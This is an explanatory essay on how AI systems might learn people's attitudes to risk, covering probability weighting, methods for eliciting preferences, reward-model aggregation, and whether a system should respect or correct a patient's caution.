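Combining learned preferences with a cautious policy can count the same caution twice. For example, a person who follows expected utility might have utilities of 0 for nothing, 0.85 for 3,000 and 1 for 4,000. The 0.85 already reflects aversion to risk, since a risk-neutral person would have 0.75. This person would choose a 90% chance of 4,000 over a sure 3,000, because 0.9 is more than 0.85. If an engineer learns these utilities correctly but trains the system to maximise average utility in the worst half of cases, the gamble scores only 0.8, because it pays nothing in a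 fifth of those cases. The system therefore takes the sure 3,000, although the person would have gambled.

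## Which lotteries should people be asked to compare?

A learner may attribute a person's caution to the wrong cause if different causes would produce the same answers to its questions. Suppose every question offers a choice between a sure amount and a gamble that pays either a single prize or nothing. Ann's utility equals money, and she gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.42. Ben's utility is the square root of money, and his weight for every chance is the square root of Ann's, so he gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.65. Ann and Ben will value each of these gambles at the same sure amount, so a learner could fit their answers perfectly and still be unable to distinguish Ann from Ben.

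The ambiguity disappears if the gamble's worse outcome is also a prize. Ann values an even chance of 100 or 50 at 71, and Ben values it at 80. If the alternative is a sure 75, Ann takes the 75 and Ben takes the gamble.

A good set of questions repeats the same outcomes at several probabilities, repeats the same probabilities with several outcomes, and includes lotteries whose worst outcome is better than getting nothing. Randomly drawn lotteries rarely repeat a prize, so they are also poor tests of expected utility. To test expected utility, an engineer can add a few pairs with equal probability differences, where noise of constant size cannot produce an apparent violation.

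### Finding equal steps in utility

*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) proposed the tradeoff method, which measures utility without measuring the weights. In the paper's experiment with money, participants imagined choosing between two foreign investments whose returns depended on an election. One paid 80 if candidate 1 won and 100 if candidate 2 won. The other paid 10 if candidate 1 won and Y if candidate 2 won. Participants stated the Y that made the investments equally good.

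Among the researchers in finance who took part, the average answer was 215 (in thousands of German marks). Treat this as one person's answer, and let π be the weight that the person gives to a win for candidate 2. Then

πu(215) + (1 − π)u(10) = πu(100) + (1 − π)u(80),

which rearranges to

π[u(215) − u(100)] = (1 − π)[u(80) − u(10)].

The next question put 215 in place of 100, and the average answer was 345, so

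π[u(345) − u(215)] = (1 − π)[u(80) − u(10)].

The right-hand side and π are unchanged, so going from 100 to 215 must add as much utility as going from 215 to 345. Two more rounds gave 503 and 709. If u(100) = 0 and u(709) = 1, then 215, 345 and 503 have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The steps between amounts grow from 115 to 206, so extra money adds less and less utility.

Nobody told the participants each candidate's chance of winning, but the calculation only requires π to stay the same. It does so under rank-dependent utility and CPT because a win for candidate 2 always brings the better outcome, and in Gul's model because the worse of two outcomes always disappoints. The method also works under the usual form of regret theory, where regret depends only on the difference in utility between what a person gets and what the other option would have given. Equal regret therefore means equal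 steps in utility.

Wakker and Deneffe ran a similar experiment with years of life after an operation. They also asked more ordinary questions, such as how many years for certain would be as good as an even gamble. Participants were more cautious about years of life than about money, but the tradeoff method gave utility curves of similar shape for both. The extra caution therefore seems to come from how people treat probabilities, so probability weighting measured with small sums of money may not apply to medical outcomes.

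### From equal steps to probability weights

Once the equal steps are known, a further question can measure a weight directly. Abdellaoui (2000), in *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, looked for the probability p at which a gamble between the highest and lowest amounts is as good as one of the amounts in between. Suppose someone finds 345 for sure exactly as good as a chance p of 709, with 100 otherwise. Then

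w(p) × 1 + (1 − w(p)) × 0 = 0.5,

so w(p) = 0.5. With k steps, the amount at step j gives w(p) = j/k. The method assumes no formula for either function. When Abdellaoui fitted Tversky and Kahneman's formula to the weights afterwards, γ came out at 0.60 for gains and 0.70 for losses, almost the same as their 1992 estimates.

However, people may answer differently when they state a probability than when they state an amount, and Wakker and Deneffe's averages for years of life show how large the difference can be. The amounts 6, 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years were equally spaced in utility. Participants found an even chance of 31.5 or 6 years as good as 15.2 years for sure, which implies a weight of about 0.42 for a 50% chance. But when 20 of them stated probabilities instead, they wanted on average a 53.5% chance of 31.5 years, and otherwise 6, to give up a sure 11.3 years. That implies a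 weight of only 0.25 for a slightly higher chance. No weighting function that gives more weight to higher chances can fit both answers.

Abdellaoui tried to avoid the problem by inferring the probability from a series of separate choices. Bleichrodt and Pinto avoided it in *A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function in Medical Decision Analysis* (2000) by always having people answer in years of life. They first found six equal steps, x₀ to x₆. They then asked, for instance, which z makes a 10% chance of x₅ and a 90% chance of z as good as a 10% chance of x₄ and a 90% chance of x₃. If z is a third of a step below x₃, a gain of one step at 10% offsets a loss of a third of a step at 90%. The weight on 10% is then ⅓ / (⅓ + 1) = 0.25.

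The table shows the median weights of their 49 usable participants, if a power curve describes utility, beside the 1992 function for money.

| Chance | Median weight, years of life | 1992 function, money |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.224 | 0.186 |
| 25% | 0.320 | 0.291 |
| 50% | 0.462 | 0.421 |
| 75% | 0.630 | 0.568 |
| 90% | 0.677 | 0.712 |

Bleichrodt and Pinto could not reject the hypothesis that the weights lie on a straight line between 10% and 90%. If they do, a much simpler way to learn utilities is to ask only questions in which both lotteries give every outcome at least a 10% chance. The difference in rank-dependent value would then be proportional to the difference in expected utility, so the standard learner would recover the right utilities, and the line's flatter slope would affect only its estimate of β. This would also explain why Camerer and Harless found that expected utility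 fits well when both lotteries have the same possible outcomes. But a test on so few people could easily miss a moderate curve, and the 1992 function does curve in this range.

### Errors that carry over, and outcomes without fine grades

In the tradeoff method, each answer becomes part of the next question, so errors accumulate. The help page *Wakker & Deneffe (1996) Tradeoff Method Help* lists this as a disadvantage. If utility is linear and each answer has an independent error with a standard deviation of 20, the error in the fourth amount has a standard deviation of 40. Participants who are paid according to their answers also have a reason to exaggerate, because a higher answer improves their later options.

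Bleichrodt and Pinto simulated errors of about 5% in people's answers, and the resulting errors in the weights were smaller than 5%. These weights were averaged over the whole group, so if people's errors are independent, the error in one person's weights would be several times larger.

The method also takes more questions than the usual methods, and some people cannot finish it. Of the 54 participants in the experiment on years of life, Wakker and Deneffe dropped nine for missing or inconsistent answers and another four because no lifespan was long enough to make the two lotteries in the last question equally attractive to them.

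The most serious difficulty for reward learning is that the outcomes must vary in small steps. People can name an amount such as 215 thousand marks or 11 years, but they can't name a chatbot reply that is exactly one step more helpful than another, and a robot either drops the tray or doesn't. An engineer could sometimes add something that varies smoothly, such as a delay or a payment, but would then have to assume that its value doesn't depend on the reply or on whether the robot drops the tray.

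A learner can also apply this principle without exact matches. If the early questions compare only 50-50 gambles between two outcomes from a fixed list, the choices depend on the weighting function only through one unknown number, w(0.5). The learner can fit that number and the utilities together from ordinary noisy choices. Each probability added later brings one more unknown weight, and the engineer never has to choose a formula for w.

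### Choosing the next question from the answers so far

With 100 lotteries there are 4,950 possible pairs, so it helps to choose each question based on earlier answers. In adaptive questioning, a program keeps a probability for each model of the person and each setting of its parameters. Before each question, it works out how much the answer is likely to narrow that distribution.

The usual measure is the expected drop in entropy, which is uncertainty measured in bits. It equals the entropy of the predicted answer minus the average entropy the answer would still have if the true model were known. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to the person being Ann, who prefers 75 for sure, or Ben, who prefers an even chance of 100 or 50, and that each picks their preferred option 90% of the time. The predicted answer is then 50–50, which has an entropy of one bit. If the person's identity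 were known, 0.47 bits would remain, so the question is worth 0.53 bits. If the person takes the gamble, the probability that they are Ben rises from 50% to 90%.

Now suppose the choice is between a sure 42 and a 50% chance of 100. The answer is just as hard to predict, but Ann and Ben are both nearly indifferent, so it would reveal almost nothing about which of them is answering. A program that always asked the question whose answer it could predict least accurately could waste all its questions on choices like this.

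The program can use a model that keeps a distribution over whole utility functions, with an assumption about how smooth they are, instead of a short list of formulas. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) describes such models. They estimate their own uncertainty, which the program can use to choose questions.

Adaptive questioning can only distinguish between the models it starts with. If the person follows neither Ann's model nor Ben's, the program will keep asking about gambles on which the two models disagree, and may settle with high confidence on the less wrong model. Setting aside some questions in advance, including exact repeats, can help the engineer detect that neither model fits.

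### Why uncertain decisions can reveal more

A learner may also have to work with decisions that people were making anyway. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let the loss be c for treating someone who isn't having a heart attack and 1 − c for failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c, and not treating has an expected loss of q(1 − c). Treating is better whenever q is above c, so a learner that knows q for each patient can estimate c from the probability at which the doctor starts to treat.

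If the test results settled every case, q would always be 0 or 1. Every doctor would then make the same decisions, whatever their c, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that no algorithm could find it. When cases are uncertain, a learner can find c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from about

log(2/δ) / (dε)

decisions, where d is the density of cases near the doctor's threshold. The reason is that the learner needs at least one case just above c and one just below it. The chance that all m cases miss a stretch of width ε is at most e^(−mdε) on each side. If the values of q are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% probability. With a tenth as many cases near the threshold, it takes about 740. No method can do better by more than a constant factor.

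The useful cases are those close to the person's threshold, c. If every patient had a 50% chance of a heart attack, the person's choices would show only whether c was above or below 0.5.

The theorem assumes that the doctor minimises expected loss, makes no random slips, and knows the same true probabilities as the learner. Laidlaw and Russell extend the result to a doctor who ignores some of the evidence, such as one who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner knows which evidence the doctor uses, it needs about as many decisions as before. Otherwise, the number grows with 1/ε², and the result needs further conditions.

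They leave prospect theory to future work, but it makes a large difference to what the learner infers. Suppose a doctor regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as needless treatment, so c = 0.1, and weights probabilities by the 1992 function for losses. This doctor would start treating at a 4% chance of a heart attack instead of 10%. The learner would infer that the doctor regards a missed heart attack as 24 times as bad, and seeing more of these decisions would only make it more certain of that wrong estimate. To find the error, it would have to see the same doctor make decisions with different stakes.

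Laidlaw and Russell also point out that people treat probabilities they read about differently from those they have experienced, which is a reason to watch people instead of asking them. But this reason applies only if the system will act in situations that people know from experience. A patient who reads that an operation carries a 2% risk is in much the same position as someone answering a question about a lottery.

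### Pooling answers from many people

Few people will answer hundreds of questions about gambles, so a learner has to borrow information from others. A hierarchical model does this by estimating how a parameter varies across people and using that as the starting point for each new person. Suppose γ has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the population, and one person's answers suggest 0.4, with a standard error of 0.2. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives

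(100 × 0.7 + 25 × 0.4) / 125 = 0.64.

With ten times as many answers, the estimate would move to 0.49. The model pulls its estimates for unusual people towards the average until they have answered enough questions to support a different estimate. If people fall into distinct types, as Bruhin and his co-authors found, the model should treat the population as a mixture of types instead of a single bell curve.

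A hierarchical model has to know who gave each answer. The usual reward model for a chatbot ignores this and fits one score per response to everybody's comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that such scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others. If raters compare every pair equally often, then at the best fit the scores s satisfy

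Σ σ(s(a) − s(b)) = Σ P(a chosen over b)

for each option a, with both sums running over the other options b. A higher score means a larger left-hand side, so the scores must rank the options by their total win rates.

This makes the choice of lotteries matter in an unexpected way. Suppose 60% of raters prefer 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000, and 40% prefer the gamble. If these are the only options, the sure amount gets the higher score. Now suppose we add an 80% chance of 3,900, which everyone ranks just below the first gamble.

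| Option | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure | 60% |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 70% |
| 80% chance of 3,900 | 20% |

The better gamble now gets the highest score, although nobody's preferences have changed and most people still prefer the sure amount. The theorem assumes that the learner can give each option any score. A learner that calculates a lottery's score from the utilities of its outcomes is more constrained, so its ranking may not match the Borda count exactly.

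The Borda count can also disagree with average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it and 20% gain 20, mentioning it raises average utility by 3.2 but loses four comparisons in five. The two rankings agree if people's differences from the average are independent and identically distributed across options. In general, though, no amount of anonymous comparison data is enough to identify the option with the highest average utility.

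Their partial remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each response, which shows where raters disagree. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Scoring each reply by the bottom 1% of its distribution cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This builds in caution about disagreement between raters, but it does not measure how any of them feels about risk.

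### Changing how people answer

An engineer can try to bring people's answers closer to the preference model instead of fitting the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a vehicle earns points by collecting coins and reaching a goal. Participants learned how points were earned and then compared pairs of short trips. The researchers tried to move participants' answers towards either the partial return model, in which people prefer the trip that earned more points, or the regret model, in which they prefer the trip with the better decisions. For example, buying a lottery ticket that wins looks good under partial return but may still have been a mistake under regret.

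| What the researchers changed | Target model | People (changed / control) | Shift towards the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each trip's score under the model | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Showed each trip's score under the model | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Trained people to use the model | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Trained people to use the model | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
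| Trained people, then switched to a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Trained people, then switched to a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | None |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Small, p < 0.05 |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Small, not significant |

The p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the tests count every answer separately and about ten people supplied all the answers in most groups. Following a model more closely also didn't always give a better reward. People trained to use partial return in the original game followed it closely, but the rewards learned from their answers led to good behaviour less often than rewards learned from the control group's answers. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to favour a third model, based on expected results, moved people significantly towards regret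 instead.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that their methods might extend to attitudes to risk, which they did not study. They say that they change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward. They could check the learned rewards because they had set the points themselves, but researchers learning a patient's real preferences would have no known values to check against.

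The obvious way to train people to compare lotteries would be to teach them to multiply each prize by its probability. The standard learner would then fit their answers almost perfectly, with utility proportional to money, even if they had been very cautious before. But it would have recovered the rule they were taught, so the improved fit would be no evidence that it had found what they value. It would be more informative to test whether they still choose this way weeks later, with real stakes and no reminder of the rule.

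## Should a system act on the risk attitudes it learns or correct them?

Suppose a learner finds that a patient weights probabilities and so turns down treatments that would maximize their expected utility. The system should act on the patient's caution if it reflects what they want, but if it comes from misjudging the odds, acting on it could shorten the patient's life by years. Economists have tried to tell the two apart by removing the risk from the questions and by showing people where their choices break rules they say they accept.

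### Lotteries without the risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, a participant would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. In the version Oprea calls a mirror, the participant would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. A mirror carries no risk, so no attitude to risk can justify valuing this one at anything other than $22.50.

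Participants showed the usual patterns when valuing the lotteries. They overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, did the reverse for losses, and gave losses more weight than equal gains. They valued the mirrors similarly. Among the 184 online participants in the main experiment, the pattern that economists attribute to probability weighting was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. If the patterns came from attitudes to risk, participants should have shown them in the lotteries but not in the mirrors, and only 14% did so. People who showed the patterns most strongly in one task also tended to do so in the other (correlation 0.62).

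Difficult arithmetic does not seem to be the reason, because using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. But the patterns were stronger in people who answered quickly, contradicted themselves when a question was repeated, or did badly on a test of reflective thinking. Oprea concludes that probability weighting and loss aversion are largely mistakes, which people make because working out what a lottery is worth to them takes effort. On this view, these mistakes reveal little about anyone's taste for risk, and policymakers should not accommodate them. The effect was weaker among students who could earn five times as much, whose mirrors showed 82% of the probability weighting in their lotteries and 54% of the loss aversion.

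Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber described a possible mechanism for probability weighting in *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023). They asked people how sure they were that their valuation of a lottery was right for them, and those who were less sure showed stronger weighting. Making the lotteries harder to evaluate also strengthened the weighting. They propose that people who are unsure of their own calculation move their answer towards a default. Suppose someone's default is 50%, and they give it a weight of 0.3. They treat a 10% chance as 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22%, and a 90% chance as 78%. They therefore overweight small chances and underweight large ones, even if they neither like nor dislike risk.

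### Were the participants confused?

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed Oprea's results to a confusing experiment. Before the main tasks, 75% of participants made at least one error on questions about how lotteries and mirrors pay. Among the 25% who made no errors, the median participant valued the mirrors at exactly their expected value and the lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts.

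On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn adds that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. For example, some valued a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25. Careless answers can look like probability weighting, because random amounts are usually too high for small chances and too low for large ones. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* also traces the mirror results mainly to participants who failed a similar check. Those who passed valued the mirrors much closer to expected value.

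Oprea (2025) argues in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among participants who made no errors, the average valuation of every mirror still departed from expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three-quarters of all departures went in that direction, for mirrors and lotteries alike. He also says that the questions were meant to teach the rules, and that errors fell sharply as participants went through them. His main evidence is the correlation between people's behaviour in the two tasks, which was about as strong among participants who made no errors.

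Oprea is right that a substantial minority misvalued the mirrors, which the median doesn't show. But careless answers also err in the direction that prospect theory predicts, so neither the averages nor the three-quarters figure rules out carelessness. The correlation doesn't rule it out either, because a careless person is likely to be careless in both tasks. Wu (2025), in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, announced a revised version of the critics' comment that makes this argument.

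Choices between two options avoid the problem because random answers pull the share choosing each option towards 50%, whatever the probabilities. Data Colada describes an experiment of this kind by Wu. Participants took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when choosing between lotteries, but not with mirrors. The lottery results did not fit prospect theory perfectly, because only half the participants chose the gamble with a 10% chance of winning.

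The largest test so far has more than 4,000 participants and 74,000 decisions. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared risky choices with similar riskless ones and checked whether participants realised that the riskless tasks involved no risk. Many did not. When the researchers looked only at tasks that people had understood, or made the absence of risk more obvious, both caution about small stakes and the common-ratio effect became much weaker in the riskless tasks but remained strong in the risky ones. This is good evidence that the two patterns are not just general errors in adding up complicated options, though it doesn't prove that people would endorse them on reflection.

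Bernheim and colleagues also found that low confidence is a poor sign of a mistake. People often reported low confidence because the gamble might turn out badly, or because they found the options almost equally good. Using low confidence to identify mistakes would also imply that the people who did *not* show the common-ratio effect were the ones making them, which is the opposite of what the comparison with riskless tasks suggests. An engineer therefore shouldn't discard a patient's answers just because the patient was unsure of them.

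Even if Oprea is right, prospect theory could still describe how people choose. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, points out that Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that the behaviour they described was rational. In 1979 they wrote that such departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". Wakker regards complexity as one explanation of probability weighting, not a replacement for it. A learner that leaves out weighting will misread people's answers whether the weighting is a preference or a mistake. How the system should act on the utilities and weights it has learned is a separate decision.

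### Asking people which rules they want to follow

Another way to find out whether a choice is a mistake is to ask the person who made it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed six axioms to 110 participants, mostly students. Each axiom was written as a rule, with coloured circles standing for lotteries. Participants could let a rule make a choice for them or make it themselves, and they knew that either decision might determine their pay. 83% wanted the independence rule to choose for them. Only 14% accepted an opposite rule, which reverses a preference when both options are mixed with the same third lottery, so most people were not just agreeing to whatever the experimenters offered.

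The participants then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to provoke violations. Of those who had accepted independence, 75% violated it. The researchers showed each participant the conflict and explained it in neutral language. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Across all six axioms, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, kept their choices but dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%.

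When people resolved a conflict, they usually sided with the axiom. But the six axioms include stochastic dominance, and few people would defend violating it once they noticed they had. Independence is more controversial, so the combined 47% may not apply to it. Also, someone who accepts a rule about coloured circles may not foresee what it will require in a choice like Allais's. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that experiments of this kind all involve some "education" or "preaching".

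Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online experiment on independence alone. Participants who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to change their choices to fit the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck call this only suggestive, but it is some evidence against the idea that people revised because they had thought harder. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave students written arguments for and against independence, which converted few of those who had violated it.

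### The case for correcting

Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a way to correct risk attitudes in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (2001). They use prospect theory to interpret a person's answers, remove the effects of probability weighting and loss aversion, and recommend the option that maximises expected utility under the corrected utilities.

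Take a patient with a chronic illness who would risk an operation only if it had at least a 90% chance of restoring full health, with death as the alternative. Set the utility of death at 0 and full health at 1. Under expected utility, the illness has a utility of 0.9. Now suppose the patient treats their current health as the reference point, so that full health is a gain of 1 − u and death is a loss of u. At the point of indifference,

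w⁺(0.9)(1 − u) = λw⁻(0.1)u,

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses. With the 1992 estimates, w⁺(0.9) is 0.712, w⁻(0.1) is 0.170 and λ is 2.25, which gives u = 0.65. The patient is much less content with the illness than the answer of 90% seemed to show.

The best argument for correcting is that people want help getting what they value, and probability weighting can prevent them from getting it. A patient who underweights an 80% chance of success might refuse an operation that expected utility favors. If they accepted expected utility on reflection, they would be glad of a system that recommended the operation. Correction also makes advice consistent. A patient may choose differently when the same outcome is described as a gain rather than a loss, but the system has to settle on one answer.

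Correcting the patient's answer also has a clear danger. The corrected system would recommend any operation with more than a 65% chance of success to a patient who had asked for 90%. If the patient was unwilling to take a larger risk of death, the system would override a considered decision about their own life. The correction also uses average parameters, while Bruhin and his co-authors found that about a fifth of people hardly distort probabilities at all. A patient of that type who demands 90% may really value their present health at 0.9, in which case the correction would wrongly lower that value to 0.65.

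### The case for respecting

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that weighting outcomes by rank can be rational. Her risk-weighted expected utility has the same form as rank-dependent utility, but she interprets it differently. Someone whose risk function is r(p) = p² gives an 80% chance of doing better a weight of 0.64. They know the chance is 80%, and the lower weight reflects how much they have decided a chance of doing better should count against the risk of doing worse.

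Buchak starts from the idea that a rational person chooses good means to their ends. Expected utility theory lets people decide for themselves how much they value each outcome and how likely they think it is, but requires them to judge every gamble by its average. A person might reasonably care about other features of a gamble, such as how bad the worst outcome is and how widely the outcomes are spread. The average describes what someone would get per gamble over many repetitions, but a patient may have only one operation. Someone who puts more weight on what is guaranteed is therefore not mistaken about probabilities or about what they want.

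This also explains why someone might reject independence on purpose. In the Allais choices, one option is a guarantee when the shared 89% chance pays 100 million, but neither is when it pays nothing. A person who cares about guarantees has a reason to treat the two questions differently. Defenders of expected utility sometimes reply that such a person really cares about regret, and that the description of each outcome should include it. But if an engineer can add feelings to outcomes whenever a choice breaks the axiom, expected utility no longer rules out any choice.

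Buchak's argument applies only to risk attitudes that a person would stand by. It doesn't cover random answers, misread questions, or choices that change when the same outcome is described as a loss instead of a gain, as people's choices did when Kahneman and Tversky changed the starting amount. A system that respects probability weighting therefore still has to pick one reference point.

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán consider AI agents that act on a user's behalf with little supervision and adopt the user's attitude to risk. Such an agent could earn its user's trust, because it would not take chances that the user would have refused. But if it copies a reckless user, other people may suffer, and it may be unclear who is responsible. The researchers therefore ask what limits developers should place on the attitudes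 an agent may adopt. For example, a user may be free to risk their own savings but not to have a self-driving car take risks with pedestrians' safety.

### The case for another standard

Johanna Thoma argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) that the right attitude to risk depends on whether an agent is acting for an individual user or for someone responsible for all its decisions. A user sees one decision at a time, and many people think it reasonable to be cautious about a single decision. A designer or regulator sees thousands of similar decisions together. If the risks are independent, being cautious in each decision can make the total outcome almost certainly worse.

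The argument is strongest when all the decisions affect the same person. Suppose an agent makes 100 independent choices for one user, each between $3 for sure and an 80% chance of $4. The user values money in proportion to its amount and weights probabilities by the 1992 function. A single gamble is worth $2.43 to the user, so an agent that copied the user's single choices would always take the $3 and finish with $300. But the 100 gambles together pay $320 on average, with a standard deviation of $16. If the agent applies the same weighting function to the total the user will receive, the gambles are worth about $316, so the user's own risk attitude favours gambling every time.

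The case for judging by the total outcome is weaker when the decisions affect different people. A hospital that gives 1,000 patients a risky treatment may be almost sure of a good total, but each patient gets only one outcome, and those whose treatment fails gain nothing from others' success. Using the total as the standard therefore requires an ethical argument that gains to some people can make up for losses to others. Many public health services already reason this way when they compare treatments by the average number of healthy years they add.

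In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak argues that if we don't know the risk attitude of someone we are choosing for, we should choose as if they had the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable, but if we do know their attitude, we should use it. A system that followed this rule would start cautiously with a new user and take more risks only after learning that the user would accept them.

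### One patient and three treatments

A patient can choose a treatment that adds nine years of life for certain, one with an 80% chance of adding 16 years, or one with a 50% chance of adding 30 years. If a risky treatment fails, it adds nothing. The patient's utility is the square root of the number of added years, and they weight probabilities by the 1992 function for gains. The table shows how many certain years each treatment is worth under each approach.

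| Treatment | Respect the patient's weighting | Correct it and apply expected utility | Average years across patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 years for sure | **9.0** | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 80% chance of 16 years | 5.9 | **10.2** | 12.8 |
| 50% chance of 30 years | 5.3 | 7.5 | **15.0** |

A system that respects the patient's weighting recommends the sure nine years, while one that corrects it recommends the 80% chance of 16 years, because this has an expected utility of 0.8 × √16 = 3.2, compared with √9 = 3 for the sure treatment. A health service that wants to add as many years as possible recommends the 50% chance of 30 years. With 1,000 such patients, the service would expect to add 15,000 years instead of the 9,000 from the sure treatment, but it would also expect about 500 patients to gain nothing.

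The engineer cannot be sure what the corrected system should recommend, which makes it harder to choose between respecting and correcting the patient's risk attitudes. All three treatments offer either a single prize or nothing, and the engineer cannot separate utility from probability weighting using choices between such lotteries. If the patient instead valued years in proportion to their number and gave every chance the square of its 1992 weight, the column for respecting the patient would be exactly the same. But with the weighting removed, the corrected system would rank treatments by their average number of years and recommend the 50% chance of 30 years.

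A system that respects the patient can therefore recommend the sure treatment whichever description is right, but a system that corrects the patient's risk attitude needs the right description. The engineer could identify it using lotteries with two different prizes, such as those in Wakker and Deneffe's tradeoff method, but only with enough answers to overcome the noise. Respecting the patient depends less on the learner's model, though that doesn't make it morally better.

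Instead of choosing for the patient, the system could show them the second row of the table, explain that an adviser who judged by expected utility would recommend the 80% chance of 16 years, and ask whether they want to reconsider. This is close to what Nielsen and Rehbeck did. It would work for a major operation, but not for a car that has half a second to brake. Even with plenty of time, the system would have to be prepared for people to leave the conflict in place, as the participants did in 37% of cases.

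### When a plan comes apart halfway

If a system adopts a person's non-linear attitude to risk, it also inherits a problem with plans. Suppose the first two treatments work only for people with a particular gene, and the patient has a 25% chance of carrying it. Before the genetic test, the safe treatment offers a 25% chance of nine years and the risky one offers a 20% chance of 16. The patient's values are

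0.291 × √9 = 0.87 for the safe treatment

0.261 × √16 = 1.04 for the risky treatment.

A patient plans to have the risky treatment if a test shows they carry a particular gene. The test comes back positive. The safe treatment now offers nine years for certain, worth 3 to the patient, and the risky one offers an 80% chance of 16 years, worth 2.43. The patient switches to the safe treatment, even though they had already planned for a positive result.

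This is the common-ratio effect spread over time. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would prefer the risky treatment both before the test (0.80 to 0.75) and after it (3.2 to 3). The test multiplies both expected utilities by four, so it cannot change their order. A system that corrects the patient's weighting therefore avoids this problem, as does one that maximises average years.

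A system that keeps the weighting can deal with the problem in one of three ways:

- It can replan after each event and do whatever looks best at the time. It would book the risky treatment, then cancel it after a positive test and book the safe one. If bookings and cancellations cost money, every patient who tested positive would pay extra for a treatment they could have booked at the start.
- It can commit to its original plan. It would keep the risky booking after the test, even though the patient would now choose the safe treatment.
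- It can predict its later choice and plan around it. Since it knows that it will switch after a positive test, it would book the safe treatment immediately. This saves the cancellation fee, but before the test the patient prefers the risky plan and would even pay something for a booking that nobody could change.

Mark Machina defended a version of commitment in 1989. He argued that someone who rejects independence has no reason to treat the rest of a plan as a fresh start, because risks they have already run can still matter to them. The patient who tested positive had faced a 75% chance of getting nothing, and may judge the remaining options with that in mind. This removes the inconsistency, but the system has to keep a record of the risks each person has already faced. Two patients with the same test results and options could receive different treatments because one had been less likely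 to get that far.

An engineer's choice of planning method determines which of these solutions a system uses, even if the engineer never considered the problem. A reinforcement learning method that optimises the whole policy at once, as in the loop based on local utilities, produces a system that commits, provided that nobody retrains it halfway. A robot that recalculates its best plan at every step behaves like the system that reboots. A program that works backwards from the last decision, assuming that each later decision will follow the preferences held when it is made, plans around its own future choices. Engineers should therefore consider these differences as well as speed when they choose a method.

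### Are preferences the right target?

The patient sincerely prefers the risky plan before the genetic test and the safe treatment after it, so "do what the patient prefers" does not determine which preference the system should follow. Improving the reward model would not resolve this, because it already represents both preferences correctly.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are a poor target because people often construct them when asked, from values and reasons that the preferences do not fully capture. They also argue that rationality does not require people or machines to maximise expected utility. They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected could agree on.

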